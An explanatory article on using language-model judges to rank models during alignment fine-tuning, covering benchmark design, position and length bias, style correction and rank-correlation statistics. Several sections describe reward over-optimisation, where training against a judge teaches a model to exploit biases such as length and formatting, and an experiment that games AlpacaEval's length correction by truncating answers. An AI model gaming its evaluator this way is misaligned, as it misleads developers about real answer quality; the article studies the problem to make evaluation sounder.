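# Automatic rankings as feedback in alignment fine-tuning, and the risk of optimising against them

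## What an automatic ranking is and where it enters fine-tuning

An automatic ranking orders language models by the quality of their answers, as judged by another language model instead of people. Developers use these rankings throughout alignment fine-tuning, the training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant that follows instructions and answers as people prefer. Before this training, the model has only learned to continue text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions.

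Fine-tuning usually starts with supervised learning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to produce similar ones. Preference optimisation uses comparisons. Each training item has a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method of this type. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, a scorer gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers then call the model a policy, meaning a rule for producing answers. If the scorer was trained on human comparisons, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers combine these stages in different orders and often repeat or skip some.

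This leaves the developer with many versions of one model, and someone has to judge which are better. Some versions are checkpoints, which are saved states from different points of a training run, and others come from runs with different data, settings or methods.

### Why a judge stands in for people

Answer keys make multiple-choice tests easy to score, but they miss much of what fine-tuning changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) noted that users strongly preferred fine-tuned chat models to their base models, while standard tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, could not effectively distinguish the two. In one example, two models were asked to explain, with three examples, how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model, gave three variations on "increasing the money supply", while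 Vicuna-13B, its fine-tuned descendant, explained the effects on loan rates, inflation and jobs.

No answer key could list every good reply to that question. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, so they give a low score to a good answer that is worded differently. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) points out that newer neural metrics have a related problem, because it is hard to collect references diverse enough to cover the valid answers.

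People can compare two answers without an answer key, and Chatbot Arena is the largest public attempt to collect such comparisons. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for one before the site reveals their names. The site converts the votes into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, where the gap between two ratings gives an expected share of wins. The platform began as a Berkeley research project, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026, though most of the papers use the oldest name. It has more than 5 million monthly users. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major laboratory uses it and that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

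Even at that size, votes are slow to separate models of similar strength. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, reported that in mid-November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall board with 1,526 points (±10) after 4,273 votes, while Gemini 4 Argon had 1,522 (±5) after 20,779. A four-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 50.6% of comparisons, and the site treats the two models as tied.

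A developer in the middle of a training run cannot wait for thousands of votes on each version. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, report that human evaluation needs more than 10,000 prompts per model, while their automatic benchmark uses 500 and costs about $20. Evaluating twenty checkpoints would therefore take at least 200,000 human comparisons, or about $400 with the automatic benchmark. Dubois and colleagues say that live human evaluation is too costly to use in model development.

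So a strong language model is given the question and the two answers and instructed to choose the better one instead. Zheng and colleagues thought this could work because such models have often been trained with RLHF and so reflect human preferences to some degree. In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

### The four components of an automatic bencher

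An automatic ranking requires more than a judge. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the complete procedure for ranking models a "bencher" and divide it into four components.

- **The input set** is the list of prompts that every model has to answer.
- **The evaluation model** is the judge. It may be a general model with a suitable prompt, or a model that its makers fine-tuned for judging. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judges, also includes multi-agent judges and reward models, which score each answer separately so that the higher score wins.
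- **The evaluation type** is the form of the verdict. A pointwise verdict gives one answer a score. A pairwise verdict says which of two answers is better, sometimes on a five-point scale from much worse to much better.
- **The aggregation method** turns the separate verdicts into one score per model, for instance by a mean or a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the model's answer.

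The number of verdicts a ranking needs depends largely on the evaluation type. With n models and m prompts, pointwise scoring takes mn verdicts. Comparing every model with every other takes mn(n − 1), because the judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order, to offset the tendency of judges to favour an answer for its position. For 18 models and 500 prompts, that is 9,000 verdicts for pointwise scoring and 153,000 for pairwise comparison. Many benchmarks therefore compare every candidate with one fixed model, called a reference system, which reduces the pairwise count to 18,000 with both orders included.

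One prompt can show how the components fit together. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes a real user's request for Python code to search a folder and its subfolders and delete every image that is not horizontal. Suppose this is one of 500 prompts in the input set, and that both a new checkpoint and the reference system answer it. (The verdicts and totals from here on are invented.) The checkpoint's script works through all the subfolders. The reference system's script is tidy but searches only the top folder. The judge sees the request and the two scripts under neutral labels and prefers the checkpoint's. It prefers the same script when their order is reversed, so the checkpoint has two wins from this prompt.

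Repeating this for the other 499 prompts gives 1,000 verdicts in total. If the checkpoint wins 560 of them, its win rate is 56%. If a second and third checkpoint from the same run win 540 and 490, their win rates are 54% and 49%, so the first ranks highest and the developer keeps it.

Many benchmarks compute the ranking from the verdicts with a statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each candidate i a strength β_i and sets the probability that i beats the reference system r at 1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_r)). A win rate of 56% then means a strength 0.24 above the reference system, and 54% means 0.16 above. If every candidate is compared only with the reference system, ranking by strength gives the same order as ranking by win rate. Bradley–Terry is useful when candidates have faced different opponents, as on Chatbot Arena.

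The Python request contributed two verdicts in a thousand, or 0.2 points of win rate. The first checkpoint leads the second by only two points, so reversing the judge's verdicts in both orders on ten prompts would have erased the lead. When the candidates are closely related, a judge's tendency that affects only a handful of prompts is enough to determine which candidate the developer keeps.

### The benchers in common use

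Four public benchmarks recur throughout the research on fine-tuning. AlpacaEval started as a development tool for Stanford's Alpaca model, and its prompts represent what users asked in the Alpaca web demo. The current version, AlpacaEval 2.0, usually comes with a correction for answer length. MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, is the oldest and smallest of the four. It has ten hand-written questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, maths and role play, and each question has a follow-up. Arena-Hard (or Arena-Hard-Auto) consists of difficult prompts that Li and colleagues automatically selected from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Lin and colleagues count more than 57% of the Arena-Hard prompts as concerning coding and debugging. Its makers have since released version 2.0, according to the log of LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*. WildBench, now in its second version, draws on more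 than a million logged conversations between people and chatbots, and gives the judge a checklist of five to ten questions for each task.

| Bencher | Input set | Judge | Type of verdict | Reference system | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | Probability that the candidate's answer is better | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, with length correction |
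| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | GPT-4 | Score for a single answer | None | Mean score |
| Arena-Hard (2024 version) | 500 prompts | GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro | Five-point comparison, both orders | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Bradley–Terry, shown as win rate |
| WildBench V2 | 1,024 tasks | GPT-4 Turbo | Five-way comparison, or a score from 1 to 10 | Three models of different strength | Mean of comparisons, or mean score |

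The judges and reference systems in the table date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind the models that now lead Arena. Anyone who runs these benchmarks today may well replace the judge, the reference system or both, which is sensible. But the published figures for agreement with people were measured with the original combination, so agreement needs to be checked again after any replacement.

### Reporting, selecting and rewarding

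Developers put these scores to three uses, and the uses differ in how much they let the judge's mistakes shape the model.

Reporting is the least risky use of an automatic ranking. A team finishes a model, runs the benchmark once and publishes the result. If the judge favours long answers, the result misleads readers but doesn't change the model.

In selection, a team scores many candidates and keeps the top one, so the judge's mistakes can change which model people get. Gao and colleagues describe comparing checkpoints from one pre-trained model as an important and widespread use of benchers. Researchers also select training methods this way. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several improvements to preference optimisation into one method, uses AlpacaEval 2.0 as a measure of success, and other teams may adopt a method because of such results. But selection only chooses among models that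 training has already produced, so it can pick a model that has learned to exploit the judge's mistakes only if training produced one.

Rewarding removes that limit, because the policy is trained on the judge's verdicts. In preference optimisation, the judge can label the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, its score can serve as the reward. *FairJudge* (2026) treats model evaluation and preference-based alignment as the two practical uses of a language-model judge. Rewarding exposes far more of the policy's answers to the judge. A modest run with 20,000 prompts and eight answers to each would have the judge score 160,000 answers, and every update moves the policy towards whatever scored well, whether or not it deserved to. If a team then selects with a benchmark built on the same judge or a close relative, the selection will tend to favour the habits that the reward taught.

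In all three cases, the developer's target is better answers for users. The judge's score is a proxy, a quantity used in place of the target because the target costs too much to measure each time. When training maximises the score, researchers call it a proxy reward. The score is two steps removed from the target, because the judge imitates the votes on Chatbot Arena and those votes are themselves a proxy for quality. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" because internet users may vote on surface features and miss, say, a factual error.

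### Agreement before and after tuning

Researchers justify the judge by comparing its ranking of existing models with the human ranking. Gao and colleagues used 18 models, Li and colleagues used 20 from the top of Chatbot Arena in April 2024, and Dubois and colleagues used 38. The best benchmarks reach rank correlations with Arena above 0.9, where 1 would mean an identical order. But most of those models came from developers who were not trying to raise that particular judge's score, so a high correlation across them is weak evidence of how well the judge ranks checkpoints from a run that maximises its score.

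Dubois and colleagues explain that an automatic judge can agree with people quite well by relying on a cue that correlates with human preference. Length may be such a cue, perhaps because careful answers tend to be longer. But once model builders optimise against the judge's score, they can produce longer answers that are no more careful, and length stops predicting what people prefer. Researchers call it over-optimisation when this continues past the point where real quality stops rising or begins to fall.

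Something like this seems to have happened to AlpacaEval. Its makers left length uncorrected at first because the people in their data had similar biases. Later, when AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that models could exploit the bias in ways that human evaluators would probably not have rewarded. When Dubois and colleagues introduced the length correction, the largest falls in rank were among open models that had gone through RLHF. They read this, cautiously, as consistent with those models having exploited the bias. (It also means that the leaderboard was probably not a pure sample of untuned models even then.)

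The same paper shows that changing only the prompt can greatly change a model's win rate. One version of GPT-4 Turbo was compared with its own standard answers, so an even match would give 50%. It won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The benchmark that produced these numbers had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena. The correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, but *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) still moved another model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the length it requested.

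## Choosing the prompts, the judge and the scoring rule

Li and colleagues report that Arena-Hard matches the human ranking more closely than AlpacaEval does, and they credit Arena-Hard's prompts. But Arena-Hard also uses five-point verdicts, while AlpacaEval uses a plain choice between two answers, so either the prompts or the verdict format could explain the closer match.

Gao and colleagues separated these effects by changing one component at a time. They had 12 judges rank 18 models under many combinations of prompts, verdict types and aggregation methods, and compared each ranking with Chatbot Arena's July 2024 ranking. Their main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is near 0 for unrelated rankings. The table gives their results for two judges. Pairwise verdicts cover every pair of models in both orders, except in the last row.

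| Verdict and aggregation | Llama-3.1-70B, AlpacaEval prompts | Llama-3.1-70B, Arena-Hard prompts | GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval prompts | GPT-4 Turbo, Arena-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, mean | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Pointwise, Bradley–Terry | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Binary pairs, Bradley–Terry | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Five-point pairs, Bradley–Terry | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
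| Binary pairs against GPT-4 only, Bradley–Terry | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

All 12 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so a current judge might narrow some of these gaps. The correlations also cover models of quite different quality, and Gao and colleagues found much weaker agreement on models of similar quality.

### The prompts

To build Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues first removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts from their 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They grouped the rest into 4,000 topics by similarity of meaning. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Li and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics with a mean score below five. Just over 500 topics remained, and they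 drew two prompts from each of 250.

The prompt "Yo, what up my brother" scored 0 out of 7, while a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video scored 7. The greeting is a poor test because almost any chat model can answer it well. When Li and colleagues compared pairs of stronger and weaker models, the stronger model's win rate tended to rise with the prompt's score. Filtering also improved the overall ranking, which had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking for Arena-Hard, compared with 0.65 and 0.73 for two sets of 500 unfiltered prompts.

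The cut-off is strict, since a prompt can lack only one of the seven qualities. A request for a wedding speech needs neither technical accuracy nor much problem-solving, so it would score at most five and be excluded. Li and colleagues concede that their qualities may favour technical subjects. A developer whose users mostly want help with writing could run the same pipeline on their own logs but score prompts for different qualities. Scoring 200,000 prompts cost about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo, or $45 with Llama-3-70B.

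In the controlled comparison, Arena-Hard prompts gave a higher correlation than AlpacaEval prompts for all 12 judges when the judges gave binary verdicts on pairs of answers. The correlation for Mixtral-8x7B, for example, rose from 0.53 to 0.74. The tables show exceptions among pointwise scores, although Gao and colleagues write that Arena-Hard prompts "always" do better. With Bradley–Terry aggregation, the correlation for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 0.88 to 0.72 on the Arena-Hard prompts, which are harder, and the correlations for Mixtral and Qwen-2.5-72B fell too. Perhaps these judges are less accurate at scoring an answer to a hard question when they have no other answer to compare it with.

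### The judge

With binary pairs on Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3.1-70B all scored 0.93 to 0.94, and differences that small mean little across 18 models. The other judges did worse, from 0.84 for Qwen-2.5-72B down to 0.28 for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-7B. A model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it judges. On AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen-2.5-72B stayed below 0.5, while Llama-3.1-70B, which is about the same size, reached 0.90.

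One reason to use an open-weight judge is cost. Gao and colleagues estimate that running Llama-3.1-70B takes about 5 cents of electricity per million tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-4 Turbo, although their estimate leaves out hardware. A developer who holds the weights can also keep using the same judge, whereas a provider may withdraw or update a hosted model mid-project.

Combining judges can also help. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo reached a correlation of 0.93 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.95, while the two together reached 0.97. GPT-4 Turbo alone ranked OpenAI's models an average of 0.6 places higher than people did, and Anthropic's 0.8 places lower. The two judges together ranked OpenAI's models 0.4 places lower than people did, and Anthropic's 0.4 places higher. These averages cover only nine models, so they are weak evidence about how much bias a second judge removes.

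### The type of verdict

Five-point verdicts allow a bad loss to count for more than a narrow one. Gao and colleagues use a conversion from Arena-Hard that counts "much better" as six wins, "better" as two, and a tie as one win for each side.

This extra detail usually made the ranking worse. With Llama-3.1-70B on AlpacaEval prompts, the correlation was 0.90 for binary pairs and 0.50 for five-point pairs. With GPT-4o, it fell from 0.88 to 0.66. Gao and colleagues suspect that weaker judges have trouble following the more complicated instructions. The weights may make this worse, because a judge that chooses "much better" too readily triples the effect of its mistakes. The exceptions were on Arena-Hard prompts, where Qwen-2.5-72B improved from 0.84 to 0.92 and GPT-4 Turbo gained about 0.01. Binary verdicts are therefore safer for a judge that nobody has tested on the five-point scale.

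For pointwise scoring, Gao and colleagues had the judge rate each answer from 0 to 9, then averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A judge that put 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 would give a score of 7.4. The strongest judges did well with this method, and GPT-4o reached 0.96 on Arena-Hard prompts, slightly higher than with binary pairs. Many of the smaller open models did much better with pairs, but GPT-4o-mini did better with pointwise scores on both prompt sets (0.87 against 0.68 on AlpacaEval's), so it's worth trying both methods on the judge in question.

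### Position bias

Newer judges vary widely in how much an answer's position affects their verdicts. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a negligible effect for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a strong preference for the second answer in Claude-Haiku-4.5. In 908 comparisons where Claude-Haiku-4.5's verdict changed when the answers were swapped, it chose the second-placed answer both times in 794 cases and the first-placed answer both times in one. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which had eight judges assess answers containing advertising, found that swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average, and 24% for the most stable judge.

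The bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). This is a problem when comparing checkpoints, whose answers are often very similar. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found a related bias in pointwise scoring, where the order in which a rubric lists the possible scores affects which score the judge picks.

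When a pair is judged in both orders, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting the verdict if it stays the same and recording a tie if it changes. This gives the same win rate as counting both verdicts, because a win and a loss average to a tie. Dubois and colleagues note that AlpacaEval instead randomises the order, which needs only one verdict per prompt and cancels position bias on average.

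### From verdicts to a ranking

Suppose a developer compares checkpoints A, B and C on 100 prompts, judging each pair in both orders, and the judge leans towards the second answer. (The numbers are invented.)

| Pair | Wins for the first-named when shown first | Wins for the first-named when shown second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 48 of 100 | 68 of 100 | 116 of 200 |
| A against C | 52 of 100 | 72 of 100 | 124 of 200 |
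| B against C | 45 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 110 of 200 |

If the judge had always seen A's answer before B's, B would have looked better, with 52 wins to 48. When the judge sees the answers in both orders, A wins 58% of the comparisons.

Against its two opponents, A wins 116 + 124 = 240 of 400 comparisons, a win rate of 60%. B wins 84 + 110 = 194, or 48.5%, and C wins 90 + 76 = 166, or 41.5%.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry ranking means finding the strengths β that make the observed verdicts most probable. These strengths maximise the sum of w_ik × log P(i beats k) over all ordered pairs, where w_ik is the number of times i beat k. Only differences in strength matter, so C can be fixed at 0. The best fit then gives B a strength of 0.19 and A a strength of 0.50. The model's probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + e^−0.31), or about 58%, as in the data.

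Both methods rank the checkpoints in the order A, B, C. They always give the same order when every pair of candidates is compared equally often, and Gao and colleagues found identical correlations for the two methods in that case. The orders can differ when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose the developer adds checkpoint D but compares it only with C, and D wins 108 of 200 comparisons. D's win rate of 54% puts it ahead of B, which was also compared with A, but its Bradley–Terry strength of 0.16 puts it behind B.

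The model can also estimate position bias directly if display order is added as a term in the equation, as *DIAL* (2026) describes. In this example, being shown first lowers an answer's log-odds of winning by about 0.42, whichever checkpoint wrote it. A developer who has varied which answer appears first can estimate this effect and remove it without judging every pair twice.

The developer must also choose whether to average pointwise scores or convert them into pairwise wins. On AlpacaEval prompts, Llama-3.1-70B's scores gave a correlation of 0.56 when averaged and 0.88 when converted into wins and aggregated with Bradley–Terry. Gao and colleagues found that most scores from judges of this sort were nearly the same, so the averages barely separated the models. Comparing scores on the same prompt preserves the small differences. If one model scores 0.1 higher on nine prompts and 2 points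 lower on the tenth, it loses on the mean but wins nine of the ten comparisons. Which result is right depends on whether the tenth score reflects a terrible answer or an erratic judge. With GPT-4o's scores on Arena-Hard prompts, the mean did slightly better than Bradley–Terry, which suggests that those scores could be taken at face value.

### Spending a fixed number of verdicts

With three checkpoints, comparing all pairs costs the same as comparing each checkpoint with a reference system, since both take six verdicts per prompt. With more checkpoints, comparing all pairs becomes more expensive. For twenty checkpoints and 500 prompts, at 2,000 tokens per comparison and Gao and colleagues' price for GPT-4 Turbo, it would cost $1,900, against $200 with a reference system.

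Comparing every system with a single reference, instead of comparing all pairs, loses little accuracy. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge on Arena-Hard prompts, the correlation fell from 0.94 with all pairs to 0.93 with GPT-4 as the only opponent. Gao and colleagues also tried each of the 18 models as the reference and found that, for most strong judges, stronger references gave worse rankings. They leave the reason open, but it may be that a very strong reference beats nearly every system, so the results do little to separate the losers. For checkpoints, a reference of similar quality, such as the model training started from, may therefore be better than the best model available.

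Gao and colleagues also kept the total number of verdicts fixed while varying the number of prompts. Agreement with people fell as they used fewer prompts and more comparisons on each. This makes sense because verdicts on the same prompt are not independent. If a checkpoint happens to be good at using the programming library that a prompt mentions, it may beat every opponent on that prompt, but ten such wins are still evidence about only one library.

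The variance of a win rate shows the size of the effect. Let m be the number of prompts and k the number of comparisons on each. Part of the variance comes from which prompts the developer happened to choose, and part from the individual verdicts:

variance = (prompt variance / m) + (verdict variance / mk)

The second term depends only on the total number of verdicts, but the first shrinks only with more prompts. Take a prompt variance of 0.10 and a verdict variance of 0.15, which are plausible for an even contest. A thousand prompts with one comparison each give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. A hundred prompts with ten comparisons each give 3.4, at the same cost in verdicts. (The checkpoints do have to answer more prompts, which isn't free.)

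### Correcting for length and style

Swapping the answers cannot remove a preference for long ones, because the long answer is still long in the other position. Dubois and colleagues correct AlpacaEval for this with a regression that predicts each verdict from three terms:

P(candidate wins) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction term)

Here logistic(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), d is the candidate's length minus the reference system's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this candidate. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer has almost no further effect on the length term. The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder than others for the reference system.

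After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities. This estimates the win rate the candidate would have had if its answers had been as long as the reference system's. For example, suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.9, the instruction term is ignored, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference's. The length term is then 0.9 × 0.76, or about 0.69, and the predicted win rate is 57%. Setting the length term to zero lowers the predicted win rate to 40%.

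The correction can be large for real models too. One version of GPT-4 wrote answers a little over half as long as the reference system's, and the correction raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2%. A fine-tuned Mistral model that submitted the best of 16 attempts wrote longer answers than the reference system, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the bootstrap p-value for that improvement was 0.07, so it may be due to chance.

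A correction for length can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut almost all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the reference answers and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, so a simple version of the correction raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

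*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) extended the method to formatting, using human votes. Its style control adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences in length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, so the length difference is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most frontier models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the style features.

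Arena-Hard also offers style control for its automatic judge. Li and colleagues tested it by giving models different instructions about style. Telling Llama-3.1-70B to answer in as much detail as possible raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. They conclude that nobody can game the style-controlled score through length or markdown. That seems too strong, since they tried only four instructions on three models and trained none of them against that score.

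Their results also show how hard it is to tell whether a correction has removed the right amount of style's effect. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 78.6 normally and 61.7 when told never to use markdown. Style control narrowed the gap, but only to 75.5 against 62.5. The remaining gap may be there because the instruction made the answers worse, or because the correction didn't fully remove the judge's preference for formatting.

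A regression can only correct for features that someone has thought to include. Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to its controls. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. With the new controls, the ranking changed again: Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Correcting for length may also take away some of the credit an answer deserves, because length and quality can have a common cause. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and more likely to be right. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give this example and call for randomised trials. Removing style also doesn't make a judge better at checking content. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation between them. The length correction is still worth using, particularly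 when training may have taught a model to write at length, but it doesn't replace tests of whether the answers are correct.

### Learning how much each prompt should count

The methods so far give every prompt the same weight. BenchAlign, which Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) present in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, learns the weights instead. It works on tests with answer keys, such as multiple-choice questions, so it needs no judge once the weights are set.

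Each model i has a list x_i of its results on the questions, and its score s_i = w · x_i is the sum of those results, weighted by w. Training starts from a preference ranking of some models and adjusts w so that preferred models score higher. For each pair in which i ranks above j, the loss is log(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)), which is large when the scores put the pair in the wrong order. If preferred models tend to get a question right and the others get it wrong, that question gains weight. A question that every model answers correctly has no effect on the order.

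Gutierrez and colleagues used about 4,400 models and 21,000 questions. In one test, they learned the weights from models with fewer than 70 billion parameters and then ranked larger ones. For one measure of helpfulness, the correlation with the target ranking rose from 0.15 with equal weights to 0.71 with learned weights. For another, it reached only 0.33, slightly above the 0.31 from using the single most suitable task.

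These target rankings came from reward models that scored answers to a separate set of prompts. Gutierrez and colleagues had no human votes on that scale, so the 0.71 measures agreement with the reward models, and the weights may reproduce those models' faults. The method also needed around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. Twenty models could be enough only if they were the right ones, and Gutierrez and colleagues found no way to identify those in advance.

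## Measuring how well the ranking agrees with people

Spearman's ρ, the rank correlation that Gao and colleagues mainly use, compares each model's position in the bencher's ranking with its position in the human one. With n models and no ties, where d is the difference between a model's two positions, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings of models agree. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

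Suppose people rank five models A, B, C, D, E. One bencher ranks them B, A, C, E, D and another ranks them B, C, A, D, E. Each bencher reverses two of the ten pairs, so Kendall's τ is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6 for both. Spearman's ρ is 0.8 for the first but 0.7 for the second, because it squares each model's difference in rank and so penalises moving A down two places more than moving two models one place each.

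τ is easier to interpret, since the share of pairs in the right order is simply (1 + τ) / 2 when there are no ties. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo's ρ of 0.94 with binary verdicts on Arena-Hard prompts corresponded to a τ of 0.84, which means that the bencher reversed 12 of the 153 pairs of models.

Instance-level accuracy is the share of single verdicts that match a person's. A judge that guessed would still match about half of all binary choices, so many researchers report Cohen's κ, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

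κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge matches people 80% of the time and guessing would match them 50% of the time, κ is 0.6.

### Models of similar quality

A high correlation can hide frequent mistakes about similar models, because many pairs in a typical test are easy to rank. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated τ using only pairs whose Arena ratings differed by at most a chosen threshold. They left out pairs with overlapping 95% confidence intervals, since the votes hadn't clearly separated those models.

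Agreement fell sharply for almost every bencher as the threshold decreased. With GPT-4o as judge on AlpacaEval prompts, τ was a little over 0.7 across all pairs, but 0.25 lower for pairs about 40 rating points apart, roughly the gap between Qwen-1.5-72B and the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The bencher was therefore probably ordering about three in four of these close pairs correctly.

Two checkpoints from one training run may be much closer than that. Suppose the quality of a set of models has a standard deviation of 80 rating points, and the bencher adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 25. The correlation between its scores and true quality is then

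80 / √(80² + 25²) ≈ 0.95

If quality and error both follow normal distributions, this bencher orders about 90% of randomly chosen pairs correctly. It is less accurate when two checkpoints are only 10 points apart. Each score has its own error, so the error in the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 25, or about 35 points. The better checkpoint gets the higher score with probability Φ(10 / 35.4) ≈ 0.61, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a developer who relied on this bencher would keep the worse checkpoint 39% of the time.

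For a gap of 40 points, the bencher would be right 87% of the time. For it to be right 95% of the time about a 10-point gap, its error would have to shrink from 25 points to about 4, which would raise the correlation to 0.999.

Assuming independent errors may be too pessimistic for checkpoints from one run, which often share traits that raise or lower the judge's scores. A shared error cancels when the developer compares the checkpoints. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.8, the chance of choosing the better checkpoint would rise to about 74%. The benefit shrinks if training changes those traits between checkpoints.

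People would also struggle to detect such a small gap. On the Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of comparisons, and distinguishing that from 50% would take around 4,600 votes comparing the two checkpoints.

A developer can see the gap between two models' automatic scores but not the gap between their human ratings, so Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, selected pairs by how close their automatic scores were. For AlpacaEval with length correction, τ was 0.87 across all pairs but only 0.20 for pairs less than two points apart. For Arena-Hard, it fell from 0.77 to 0.21. The two lower values mean that the benchmarks ordered about 60% of the close pairs correctly.

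Two points is also about the improvement that recent papers report on these benchmarks. Xu and colleagues say more than 90% of recent work on preference optimisation reports only AlpacaEval results, so many published gains are in the range where the benchmark is least reliable. Some of the apparent errors may come from Arena, though, because its votes may not clearly separate all of these pairs.

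Judges also produce more preference cycles, in which they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, when the models they compare are close in quality. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges on groups of three models with different gaps in quality. GPT-4 Turbo produced cycles in all four kinds of group, generally more often when the models were closer. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced more cycles than GPT-4 Turbo in every group, perhaps because it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones and fell back on biases such as position. Better prompting may not be enough to fix this, since researchers who tried six prompt templates saw only limited improvement, according to *ELSPR* (2025).

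A single ranking cannot represent cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts that every match is even. Comparing each system only with a reference can hide a cycle, because the judge may prefer A to the reference and the reference to B, which places A first, yet prefer B to A when it compares them directly. When the top two checkpoints are close, a direct comparison is therefore worth running before choosing one.

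### Accurate verdicts and accurate rankings

A judge can be right about most answers and still rank the models wrongly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checkpoint A really beats the reference system on 56% of prompts and checkpoint B on 52%. Judge X gets 30% of all verdicts wrong at random, which changes the win rates to 52.4% and 50.8%. The gap is smaller, but A still leads, and with enough prompts the developer would see it. Judge Y gets 5% of all verdicts wrong, but every mistake turns a loss for B into a win. B then appears to win 62% of the time, compared with 56% for A, and testing on more prompts would make the developer more confident in the wrong checkpoint.

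Gao and colleagues found a related discrepancy using AlpacaFarm, an earlier collection of human preference annotations. They ranked their 12 judges first by accuracy on the individual annotations, then by how closely each judge reproduced the model ranking obtained by combining those annotations. The two orders differed substantially, although the prompts and models were the same. The second order was very similar to the one based on Chatbot Arena, which used different prompts and models. A developer choosing a judge for a bencher should therefore test how well it ranks models.

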